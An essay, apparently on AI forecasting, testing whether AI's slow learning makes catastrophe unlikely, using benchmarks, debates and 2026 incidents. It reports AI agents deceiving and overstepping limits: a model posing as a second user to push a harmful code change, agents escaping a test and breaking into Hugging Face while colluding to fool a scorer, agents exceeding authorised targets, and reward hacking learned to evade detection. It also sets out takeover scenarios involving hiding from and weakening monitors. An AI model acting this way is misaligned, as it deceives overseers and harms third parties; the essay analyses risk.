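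These are impressions, not measurements, but they suggest how a limit on learning can differ from a capability ceiling. The level at which models stop improving rose from a day of human work to three weeks in roughly two years. Counting a day as 8 hours and three weeks as 120, that is a 15-fold increase, or almost four doublings. Reaching two years of work, about 4,000 hours, would take about five more. At the same rate, models would match a two-year veteran in two to three years. The trend might not last that long, because a veteran also knows why colleagues made decisions that the code doesn't explain, but so far each generation of models has exceeded the previous one's limit.

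Patel wasn't convinced that this would carry over to other work. He said very intelligent people are often ineffective in fields they don't know, and that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a fast learner with time to practise and talk to experts would do fairly well, because most fields are "pretty shallow". Patel also pointed out that developers can't put the longest tasks, such as running a successful business, inside a training environment. Greenblatt expected models trained in varied enough environments to transfer fairly well even to such tasks. He also thought developers could test models on unfamiliar real tasks lasting a few days, and treat success as some evidence about longer ones.

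They also disagreed about how much recent progress has depended on human experts. Patel mentioned a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which suggests good training environments are valuable. Greenblatt guessed that leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. He thought training environments had improved mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and were now using AI to build many of them. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5 percent of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But Reed's picture of engineers fixing one failure a week is less reassuring if AI can do most of the fixing.

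### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Mathematical results in 2026 disproved Bouchard's claim about novel ideas. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. OpenAI had already released a solution to another famous problem, Navier-Stokes, in September.

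Alpöge did more than pose the question. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started the search in an easier area of mathematics, then steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So the proof is strong evidence against a ceiling on AI's original ideas, but it isn't evidence that AI can choose and pursue a research programme alone.

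It also shows that a system can succeed at a task without any examples of that task. Nobody had ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the training data contained no proof to imitate. It did include an enormous amount of related mathematics, and Lean could check each step without a human expert. Reed's principle that skill needs practice can still be true if practice on related problems counts. But then we can't tell whether AI can do a particular task just from the lack of data about it. We also need to know how closely the task resembles others for which there is data.

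Mathematics suits AI unusually well because the work is done in written symbols and a computer can check the result. Reed makes a similar exception for programming, so AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute him. Even within mathematics, AI has been better at some tasks than others. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". In August, Patel had observed that AI could settle specific conjectures but hadn't invented anything comparable to group theory, a whole branch of mathematics. Greenblatt thought AI had produced small new theories and expected larger ones to follow.

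### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation more directly, because players have to discover each game's rules and goal for themselves. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. That changed quickly, as the scores below from ARC Prize's *Results* show. ARC-AGI-2 is an older test in which a system works out the rule of a visual puzzle from a few examples.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (percent) | ARC-AGI-3 (percent) |
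|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4 | 10.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8 | 100 |

In July, a model could solve nine in ten of the older puzzles and still fail almost completely at the games. Within two months, it was clear that this failure did not mark a ceiling on what AI could do. But the weakness was real, and Inkling 2 Small still had it in November.

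The best models also learn the games from little experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. Astra kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did.

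Astra's score depended heavily on how the test handled its memory. Its best score was 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The listed GPT-6 score matches the second arrangement. The gap between Astra's scores suggests that some apparent failures to learn were failures to keep track of what the model had already worked out, which are easier to fix.

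These results count heavily against Bouchard's view that current systems fail at unfamiliar tasks. Bouchard's example in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* was MuZero, a DeepMind program that could play 57 Atari games but would be helpless at a 58th. The results are weaker evidence about work outside games. Some of the ARC games are public, so developers could have practised on similar ones. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

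### Driving and robotics

Self-driving cars have to cope with rare situations on open roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

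The two findings are compatible because crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving, where Waymo's cars have had a great deal of practice and never get drunk or tired. Closures test how a driver handles situations it has rarely or never met. If one kind of closure comes up once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times over 270 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years would have less than an 8 percent chance of ever meeting it, yet most people would stop for a line of police cars the first time they saw one.

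People manage this because they know what police are for, which they didn't learn by driving. One commenter on Knoche's essay accepts that this background knowledge makes it unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's training data. The more useful question is why the car lacks that knowledge when a language model could easily explain what a police roadblock means.

Limited onboard memory may partly explain why self-driving cars fail in rare situations, since the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's own computer. A small network may have to use most of its capacity for common situations and leave out much of what would help in rare ones. If memory is the main problem, larger onboard computers would reduce these failures without any gain in sample efficiency. If it isn't, the failures are stronger evidence that driving systems generalise poorly.

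Robotics has worse data coverage than driving because the internet has few records of the forces and joint movements involved in handling objects. Patel told Greenblatt that robots work fairly well when a person controls them remotely. This suggests that robots are limited more by the skill of their control software than by their hardware.

Recent results are mixed. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Factory line work is repetitive, so this shows reliability more than quick adaptation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis came closer to testing adaptation by giving general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100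 attempts across ten tasks. That is impressive transfer for a model that isn't a specialised robot controller, but a 39 percent failure rate would be too high for a human worker to keep the job.

### Work that is hard to check

The strongest current evidence for Reed's side comes from long, open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do when it isn't. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. In a separate post, Narayanan attributes the failure partly to weak creativity and judgement, but says AI might overcome these limits soon.

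Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Ability is often measured by task horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in human working time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

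Both findings fit the idea that AI learns too slowly from the little feedback that messy work provides, though they don't prove it. Agents might also fail because they lack information that colleagues share in conversation, or because nobody has specified the task clearly. For example, Narayanan says many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between well-defined tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

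AI can keep improving at open-ended work even as the gap widens. Greenblatt says he struggles to name any kind of work, however hard to check, at which models haven't improved greatly since GPT-4. They may still be worse than a typical professional at parts of it. He gives the example of essay writing, for which developers can collect some human judgements even though no program can mark the result.

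In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would show that such limits were weakening. Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might teach a general ability to learn. They agreed that the evidence to watch for was transfer from games to open-ended tasks. Since then, AI has mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but expert reviewers still reject its open-ended research, so success at games has so far been a poor predictor of success at open-ended tasks.

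### A delay that varies between tasks

This evidence best fits the view that AI's abilities are uneven. AI is superhuman at some tasks whose results can be checked reliably, adequate at many others, and poor at some that a competent adult finds easy. How well it does a task depends less on whether the task is new than on how much related data exists and how quickly someone can check an attempt. That is why AI settled the Riemann hypothesis before it could be trusted to handle an unfamiliar roadblock.

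There is also good reason to expect a delay for tasks where experience accumulates slowly. Its length depends on how fast companies collect data from real work and how much transfer reduces the need for that data, and nobody can forecast either well. Greenblatt's median estimate for when AI will be able to outperform people at every job, after learning on the job, is around 2033. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 at well under one in 5,000. That confidence is hard to justify now that one of Bouchard's five reasons has proved wrong and at least one demanding test has contradicted another, that AI can't adapt to novelty.

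The case for a ceiling is weakest. It would require a task that changes faster than AI could learn it, even with the best achievable data collection and transfer from other tasks. The internal politics of one company might be such a task for today's models, since there are few events to learn from and they soon become out of date. But it is hard to show that any task will stay out of reach, and AI can now do several of the tasks that people once offered as examples. Premise 2 is therefore defensible only as a claim about what particular AI systems can't do yet.

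## Whether catastrophe requires the abilities AI lacks

Premise 3 of the reassurance argument is that catastrophe requires abilities above AI's ceiling. Even without a permanent ceiling, catastrophe could for now require abilities AI lacks, because current systems do badly at work that offers few examples and slow feedback. But either version of the premise fails if even one route to catastrophe requires only what AI already does well.

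For each route to catastrophe, it matters whether AI can practise the necessary skills beforehand or must learn them during the event, from things that happen only once.

| Route | What AI can practise beforehand | What someone must learn during the event | Effect of slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by people using AI | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | How defenders respond | Hinders it little |
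| Biological attack by people using AI | Answering questions about biology | Practical laboratory work | Hinders it somewhat, but the attacker can do some of the learning |
| Deliberate takeover by AI | Parts of it, such as hacking, research and controlling robots | How people resist | Hinders it most, at least while people are alert |
| Gradual loss of control over an AI-run economy | Most of the jobs that people hand over | Little, as long as people are satisfied | Delays it where jobs are hard to learn |
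| Accident | Routine operation | What to do when something unexpected goes wrong | May make it more likely |

Slow learning is a serious obstacle to only some of these routes, so premise 3 is too strong as a general claim.

### Cyberattacks

Breaking into computers suits a system that needs a lot of practice. A developer can build a copy of a network, let a model attack it repeatedly, and check automatically whether the model got in. For this reason, Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on AI risk, predicts that AI will find surprising new attacks. It considers surprising new forms of social manipulation much less likely, because nobody can simulate a society as accurately as they can simulate a program.

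The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public may not be able to get them to do as much.

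AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing less than threefold a year. Two models released after February exceeded both trends.

These tests may overstate how well models would do against a prepared opponent. In July, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could make easily detected mistakes and carry on. But many real victims are slow to respond. The credit agency Equifax, according to Nintil, took more than two months to notice a break-in that exposed the records of 147 million people.

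Most cyberattacks are also far from catastrophic. In 2021, criminals attacked an American oil pipeline, and its operator paid $5 million to resume operations. To cause mass death, an attack would probably have to disable something like the electricity supply for a long time. The controls of nuclear power stations generally have no internet connection, and engineers can repair damaged systems. These protections help, but none of them depends on AI needing more data than humans.

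### Biological attacks

Biology is harder to practise because much of it happens in a laboratory, but AI's knowledge of it is already strong. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had improved to well beyond PhD level. The best models have improved a great deal since then.

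Doing a biology experiment takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Results can take days or weeks, and written instructions often leave out what experienced workers do by habit. An AI system working alone would face the same shortage of practice that holds back robots.

In a deliberate attack, though, a person who can learn from few examples could do the practical work, and the AI would only have to supply knowledge that the person lacks. AI's slow learning therefore protects less against misuse than against AI acting alone. Nobody can rehearse an epidemic either, but a disease can keep spreading even if the person who released it learns nothing more.

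Knowledge tests can't measure how much this help would benefit someone without training. Measuring that would take experiments comparing people who have AI assistance with people who don't. Until those experiments are done, high scores are a good reason for concern but weak evidence about how many more people could carry out an attack.

### Why nobody can rehearse a takeover

The argument for reassurance is strongest for an AI system that tries to take power against resistance. It could practise hacking on a copy of a network, but nobody can build a copy of the world's governments, armies and companies. A real attempt would also change the situation, because people would fix whatever weakness it had exploited. The AI would then have to work out from a single failure what had gone wrong and what its opponents would do next, a kind of learning that people tend to do better than AI.

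A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each goes as expected 95 percent of the time.

| Share of surprises the planner recovers from | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 36 percent |
| Half | 60 percent |
| Nine in ten | 90 percent |

A planner that can't recover from errors will probably fail, even if it predicts each step well. Nintil argues that long plans in the real world are very hard to predict. For example, Hitler was a skilled speaker, but his rise also depended on Germany's anger after the First World War, and many possible blunders of his own or moves by his opponents could have stopped him.

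This argument has limits. People can't fully rehearse resisting a takeover either, so both sides would meet many situations for the first time. AI could also practise parts of a takeover, as armies practise parts of a war. It might wait until its chances were good, or choose a plan in which few steps depend on how people react.

Another hope is that AI won't attempt what it has never practised. Patel told Ryan Greenblatt that he used to find cheating by AI less frightening because he thought training reinforced only the tricks that had earned a reward. No training exercise includes taking over the world. Greenblatt agreed that this described some older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would write the expected answers to a test directly into a program. But he said newer models have a more general tendency to seek high scores.

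Greenblatt gave an example from an AISI cyber test in which Claude Mythos had internet access. The model tried to get a harmful change accepted into a public software project, but the maintainer refused. It then opened a second account and posed as another user to ask again, and the maintainer still refused. Greenblatt suspects that something similar had come up in training, so the example doesn't prove that the model invented the tactic. But the model did adapt to a setback within a single task, and it took an alert maintainer to stop it.

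### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gave stronger evidence of what AI agents can do in real conditions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it.

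The immediate damage was limited. The models reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, according to the Notes by Lex blog post *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident July 21 2026*. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models or datasets. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the incident as the most severe activity of its kind the company had identified from its models.

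Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She had expected to find a few agents acting separately. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

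The incident weakens the claim that AI recovers badly from surprises. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn, and the projects continued after individual agents had finished. A group can therefore build up experience even when each agent learns only during one task. Working on software made this easier because the agents could quickly see whether an idea worked.

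Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time by about the end of February 2027. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor them and gradually gain control of the company as it delegates more work. If governments and armies came to depend on the company's AI, the agents might seize power.

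The 50 percent figure is an impression, and the later steps would be harder than the first. The agents would have to hide for months from people who were looking for them, whereas the agents in July made little effort to avoid human attention. Cotra believes the July agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. Her route also requires agents to learn relatively little that is unfamiliar. Much of the work is in software, and the AI company supplies the computing power and the practice. Slow learning may hinder this route to takeover less than any other.

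### Research without politics

Cotra's scenario still ends with governments depending on AI, but Greenblatt argued in his debate with Patel that AI could transform the world without being good at politics. It would only need to master research and engineering, including designing chips, building chip factories, running other factories, and designing and operating robots. AI could then build more computing capacity and more robots, which would do more research and build still more. People might not understand what it was building, which he considers dangerous in itself.

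Patel restated the idea with a comparison. Someone who wanted to transform the eighteenth century might try to win influence in the British Parliament, but they could ignore Parliament if they had steamships, the telegraph and the Maxim gun, an early machine gun. Greenblatt agreed that this was basically his point.

The reply matters because it replaces skills that AI can hardly practise, such as winning over Parliament, with skills that it can practise much more. A computer can check many features of a chip design, and a robot can learn some movements in simulation.

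It does assume that physical experiments won't delay AI for too long. A simulation leaves things out, so engineers still have to try a new manufacturing process on real materials, and a slow learner may need more of these trials than a human engineer would. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt called the physical obstacles to a takeover a big source of uncertainty. He said people also disagree about how much thinking alone would help.

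The comparison also leaves out human cooperation. A visitor who arrives with steamships is in a much stronger position than one with only drawings, who has to persuade someone to build the ships. Nintil similarly argues that an advanced AI system sent to seventeenth-century London might be able to do very little. Today's AI benefits from a connected world with many computers, but people still own the factories and run the power stations. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the date when AI could sustain itself without people depends on humanoid robots. Until then, an AI system that turned against people would risk losing its electricity and spare parts.

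But getting people to cooperate might take little political skill. Companies would want cheaper goods, and governments would want stronger armies. Greenblatt described to 80,000 Hours what he calls a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China each build a huge robot army because they fear the other's, and then the robots seize power. The AI wouldn't have to persuade either government to build the robots.

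Greenblatt's reply shows that political skill may be unnecessary, which is enough to refute a version of premise 3 that relies on AI being bad at politics. It doesn't show that the danger is close, because AI would first have to master robotics and manufacturing, and slow learning could delay that. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2040, by any route, at about 35 or 40 percent. Patel ended the debate still unconvinced that a takeover was very likely.

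### How persuasive AI already is

Greenblatt may also have conceded too much about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

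| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points on the 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. AI's lead vanished when it had to write like the debaters, which suggests that it won by supplying more information rather than by understanding people more deeply. How it won may not matter much for risk, since nobody would force an AI system to write slowly.

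The experiments measured behaviour as well as opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The coaching results also show that people don't always learn much from a small amount of good practice. The debaters could practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what it would have written in their place, but they didn't improve significantly.

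Short conversations are the easiest part of politics to practise, because a developer can run thousands of them and measure each result within minutes. Building an alliance over several years provides much less feedback. Persuasion also has limits, however skilled the speaker. Nintil doubts that even a superhuman speaker could have convinced Germans between the wars that making paperclips was all that mattered. So the results show that AI has some political skill, but not that it could govern a country or outmanoeuvre an experienced politician.

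### A gradual handover

AI might not need to take anything by force. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the most plausible story was that people give AI everything it needs. In this story, AI cures diseases and runs profitable companies, and most people are delighted. Meanwhile, it sabotages safety research and misleads people about the results. By the time anyone objects, AI controls so much that people can't regain control.

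This route allows a lot of practice. Companies can train models on the work that customers give them, and each satisfied customer shows the developer which behaviour to encourage. Greenblatt explained to Patel how this could also teach dishonesty. The developer trains the model not to cheat in the ways people catch, but the training rewards any cheating they miss. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to cheat only where people won't find out.

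Patel wasn't sure that this would happen. Most children whose parents punish them for stealing learn not to steal, rather than to hide it. Developers can also give a model far more moral training than any child receives, and Anthropic's tests have found less bad behaviour over time, although not with every new model. Greenblatt replied that models often recognise when someone is testing them. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious, and he thinks this has roughly happened, apart from a recent increase that surprised him.

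Slow learning offers some protection, because people keep the jobs that AI can't do well. A human manager who still runs part of a company may notice that something is wrong and be able to act. It is uncertain how long this protection will last. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it so far are odd experiments, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

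The protection also depends on employers keeping people in jobs that AI does worse. A company might replace a good manager with a worse AI system because it is cheaper, and competitors might feel forced to follow. People could then lose control before AI had learned to do their jobs well.

### Accidents caused by slow learners

Low sample efficiency could also make AI more dangerous. A system might be capable enough to run something important but bad at learning from its mistakes. One forum commenter guessed that there is about a 30 percent chance that the first AI systems capable of "scary things" will be like this. The commenter's examples included building a more capable successor, major biological engineering and covering the Sahara with solar panels. The commenter worried that such a system would be too confident in its reasons for thinking a dangerous action was safe.

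Suppose a system keeps making a certain kind of mistake until it has made it *m* times, and each mistake has a probability *q* of causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster before the system learns is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

If *q*, the chance that a single mistake causes a disaster, is 1 percent, a learner that needs two mistakes to learn has about a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one that needs a hundred has a 63 percent chance. Copying the learner can raise the risk, because copies that don't share what they learn must each make the mistakes themselves.

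In another 2026 AISI cyber test, investigators identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what the institute had authorised. OpenAI says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The agents had live internet access, and their instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't. A human tester would probably have understood that the rest of the internet was off limits too. These events show that capable agents can overstep a boundary, but not that slow learning was the cause, because the agents may have understood the boundary and ignored it to finish the task.

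Some people think this kind of accident deserves little attention because a competent agent would soon stop repeating a simple mistake. Customers also don't want to pay for a system that keeps failing, which gives developers a good reason to fix the problem. The commenter accepted that these incentives would help, but thought someone might still do something foolish before more capable systems arrived.

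Frequent small accidents might make people safer by warning them. Patel expects AI to cause billions of dollars of damage, and some deaths, before it could take over the world. He hopes people would then insist on a real solution. Greenblatt thinks companies might instead fix only the failures they can see, while competition between the United States and China discourages them from stopping.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on what people let the system control after its first mistakes. In the example above, if people stopped every copy from making the dangerous decision after the first mistake, the chance of a disaster would stay at 1 percent, no matter how slowly the system learned.

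## Whether data-hungry AI could discover more efficient learning

Premise 4 of the reassurance argument is that AI will keep needing more data than humans to learn for as long as the difference matters. AI companies hope to prove this wrong. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes their plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

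One reader of his essay called this plan circular, because systems that can't learn as people do would have to work out how to build ones that can. Another replied that an inefficient system could still happen to find an efficient method through a resource-intensive search. The second reader is right that the plan isn't contradictory. Evolution is slow and wasteful, yet it produced the human brain. Engineers have also built machines that do calculations they can't do in their heads, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers.

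The objection still raises the practical question of what kind of search would find a better way of learning. If researchers can find one by trying many small variations and measuring each, an AI that learns slowly could do it with enough computing power. If it takes a rare insight drawn from a few very expensive experiments, AI's need for so much data would be a handicap. AI also doesn't have to make the discovery alone. Even if language models are a dead end, they may speed up researchers working on other approaches.

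### Small experiments with quick results

In his debate with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt argued that much of AI research is easy for models to practise. For example, a developer can give a model eight H100 chips and ask it to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The result is a number, so no human has to mark it. Patel suggested an exercise closer to the present question, in which the model must build a system that improves each time it plays the same video game. Developers could also review the real experiments a model had run and reward it for the ones that turned out well.

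A company could run far more of these exercises than a person could. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of perhaps 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI set aside 1 percent of them for hour-long exercises that each used eight chips, its models could complete 60,000 exercises a day. A person who ran ten experiments every working day would need about 24 years to do as many.

Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways better suited to this training than mathematics is. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished, but a researcher who wants to halve a model's training time can see when they are halfway there. Improvements also tend to combine without interfering. Suppose each one reduces the data a model needs by a factor of 1.1. Ten would reduce it by a factor of 2.6, and 73 would reduce it a thousandfold. A large automated workforce might find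 that many. This approach would fail, though, if human efficiency depends on one mechanism that brings no benefit until it is complete.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects steady work to achieve a lot. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and mostly chooses Lego, because researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. He doubted in May that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but thought it might not need to. He gave a more than 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

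Two of the tests he cites show how uneven the evidence was then. In one, a model tries to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In the other test, PostTrainBench, AI systems try to improve small language models through further training. The best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, while versions trained by the companies' own researchers scored 51 percent. Neither test required a model that could learn from less data.

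### Large runs and research judgement

Greenblatt expects AI to have the most trouble with decisions about large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. If a training run takes half of a company's chips for three months, the company can do at most eight a year. Practice on small models helps only if the lessons carry over to large ones. Clark describes a team of Anthropic's AI agents that worked on a safety problem and, at a small scale, beat a method the company had designed, but the result did not yet carry over to a production model.

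Companies can partly avoid this problem by training smaller models more often. Greenblatt thinks they already do this, accepting somewhat weaker models in return for learning faster. Companies can also teach AI to catch the subtle bugs that seem to have spoiled some large runs, by planting bugs in training programs and rewarding the model for finding them.

Research judgement is harder to teach. It includes knowing which large experiment to run first and which settings to choose when there is little evidence. Greenblatt says AI can already match mediocre researchers, but that such researchers contribute little. He expects models' judgement to improve as they train on more kinds of research.

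Patel is less sure, and gives the discovery of scaling laws as an example. That discovery eventually helped OpenAI train GPT-4, but first someone had to think to ask how a model's size and its data should grow together. Training a model to lower the loss of small networks might never lead it to that question. Greenblatt answers that scaling laws take very little time to explain, and that machine learning has few ideas as deep as those in mathematics. Patel suspects researchers will have used up the easy ideas by 2030.

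The history of reasoning models gives some support to both Greenblatt and Patel. Greenblatt believes that researchers could probably have used RL to teach GPT-3 to reason in writing, with interesting results, if they had handled the details well. Patel pointed out that many people were trying to make models reason in 2022, but they succeeded only once companies had far more computing power. Greenblatt said that extra computation can make up for bugs and poorly chosen settings. If he is right, better researchers could have made the discovery earlier. Similarly, today's hardware could be enough for a more efficient way of learning, but researchers might abandon it because they used the wrong settings in their first attempts.

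### What research agents already do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

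The agents needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

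Although a doubling in seven months is fast, the figures cover only the tasks researchers choose to hand over, and a search for a new learning algorithm could take months or years. The agents' poor results on inference code are surprising, since a computer can test whether code works. They possibly did badly because this code depends on OpenAI's private systems, which the public text in a model's training data doesn't describe.

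### How much progress depends on human experts

Even a skilled automated researcher might need data that only human experts can supply. Patel believes that such data underlies most recent progress. He doubts, for instance, that anyone who had GPT-3.5 in 2022 could have made it good at programming without human experts. If each new skill requires experts to demonstrate it and grade attempts at it, automating the rest of AI research won't help as much.

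Patel also cites how quickly rivals catch up as evidence that data matters more than training tricks. Models whose weights anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can train on a closed model's public answers, and so benefit from its data, but can't see the settings and tricks its developer used. The inference is shaky because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including a better algorithm. Copying them would help a rival catch up whether data or tricks mattered more.

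Greenblatt thinks companies could use a quarter as much expert data as they do now without losing much. To separate the effect of the experts from that of better methods, he imagines two versions of the final stages of training, one with today's methods and very few experts, and the other with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well.

Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running a related experiment that should show how much of the progress in pretraining came from algorithms and how much from data. They are training models with the best algorithms of each year since 2019 on 2026 data, and with today's best algorithm on each year's data.

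Part of the dispute is about what counts as data. Text collections have improved a great deal since 2019, but Greenblatt says this is mostly because researchers learned which web pages to keep. They can study that with some chips and no outside experts, so he counts it as progress in algorithms. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly calls research on data the foundation of algorithmic progress. Premise 4 depends on whether AI could do this work itself. AI can already filter web pages and build programming exercises, but it can't write down the experience of a chip engineer whose work nobody has recorded. This is least likely to be a problem in AI research, because the companies employ the experts and can record what they do.

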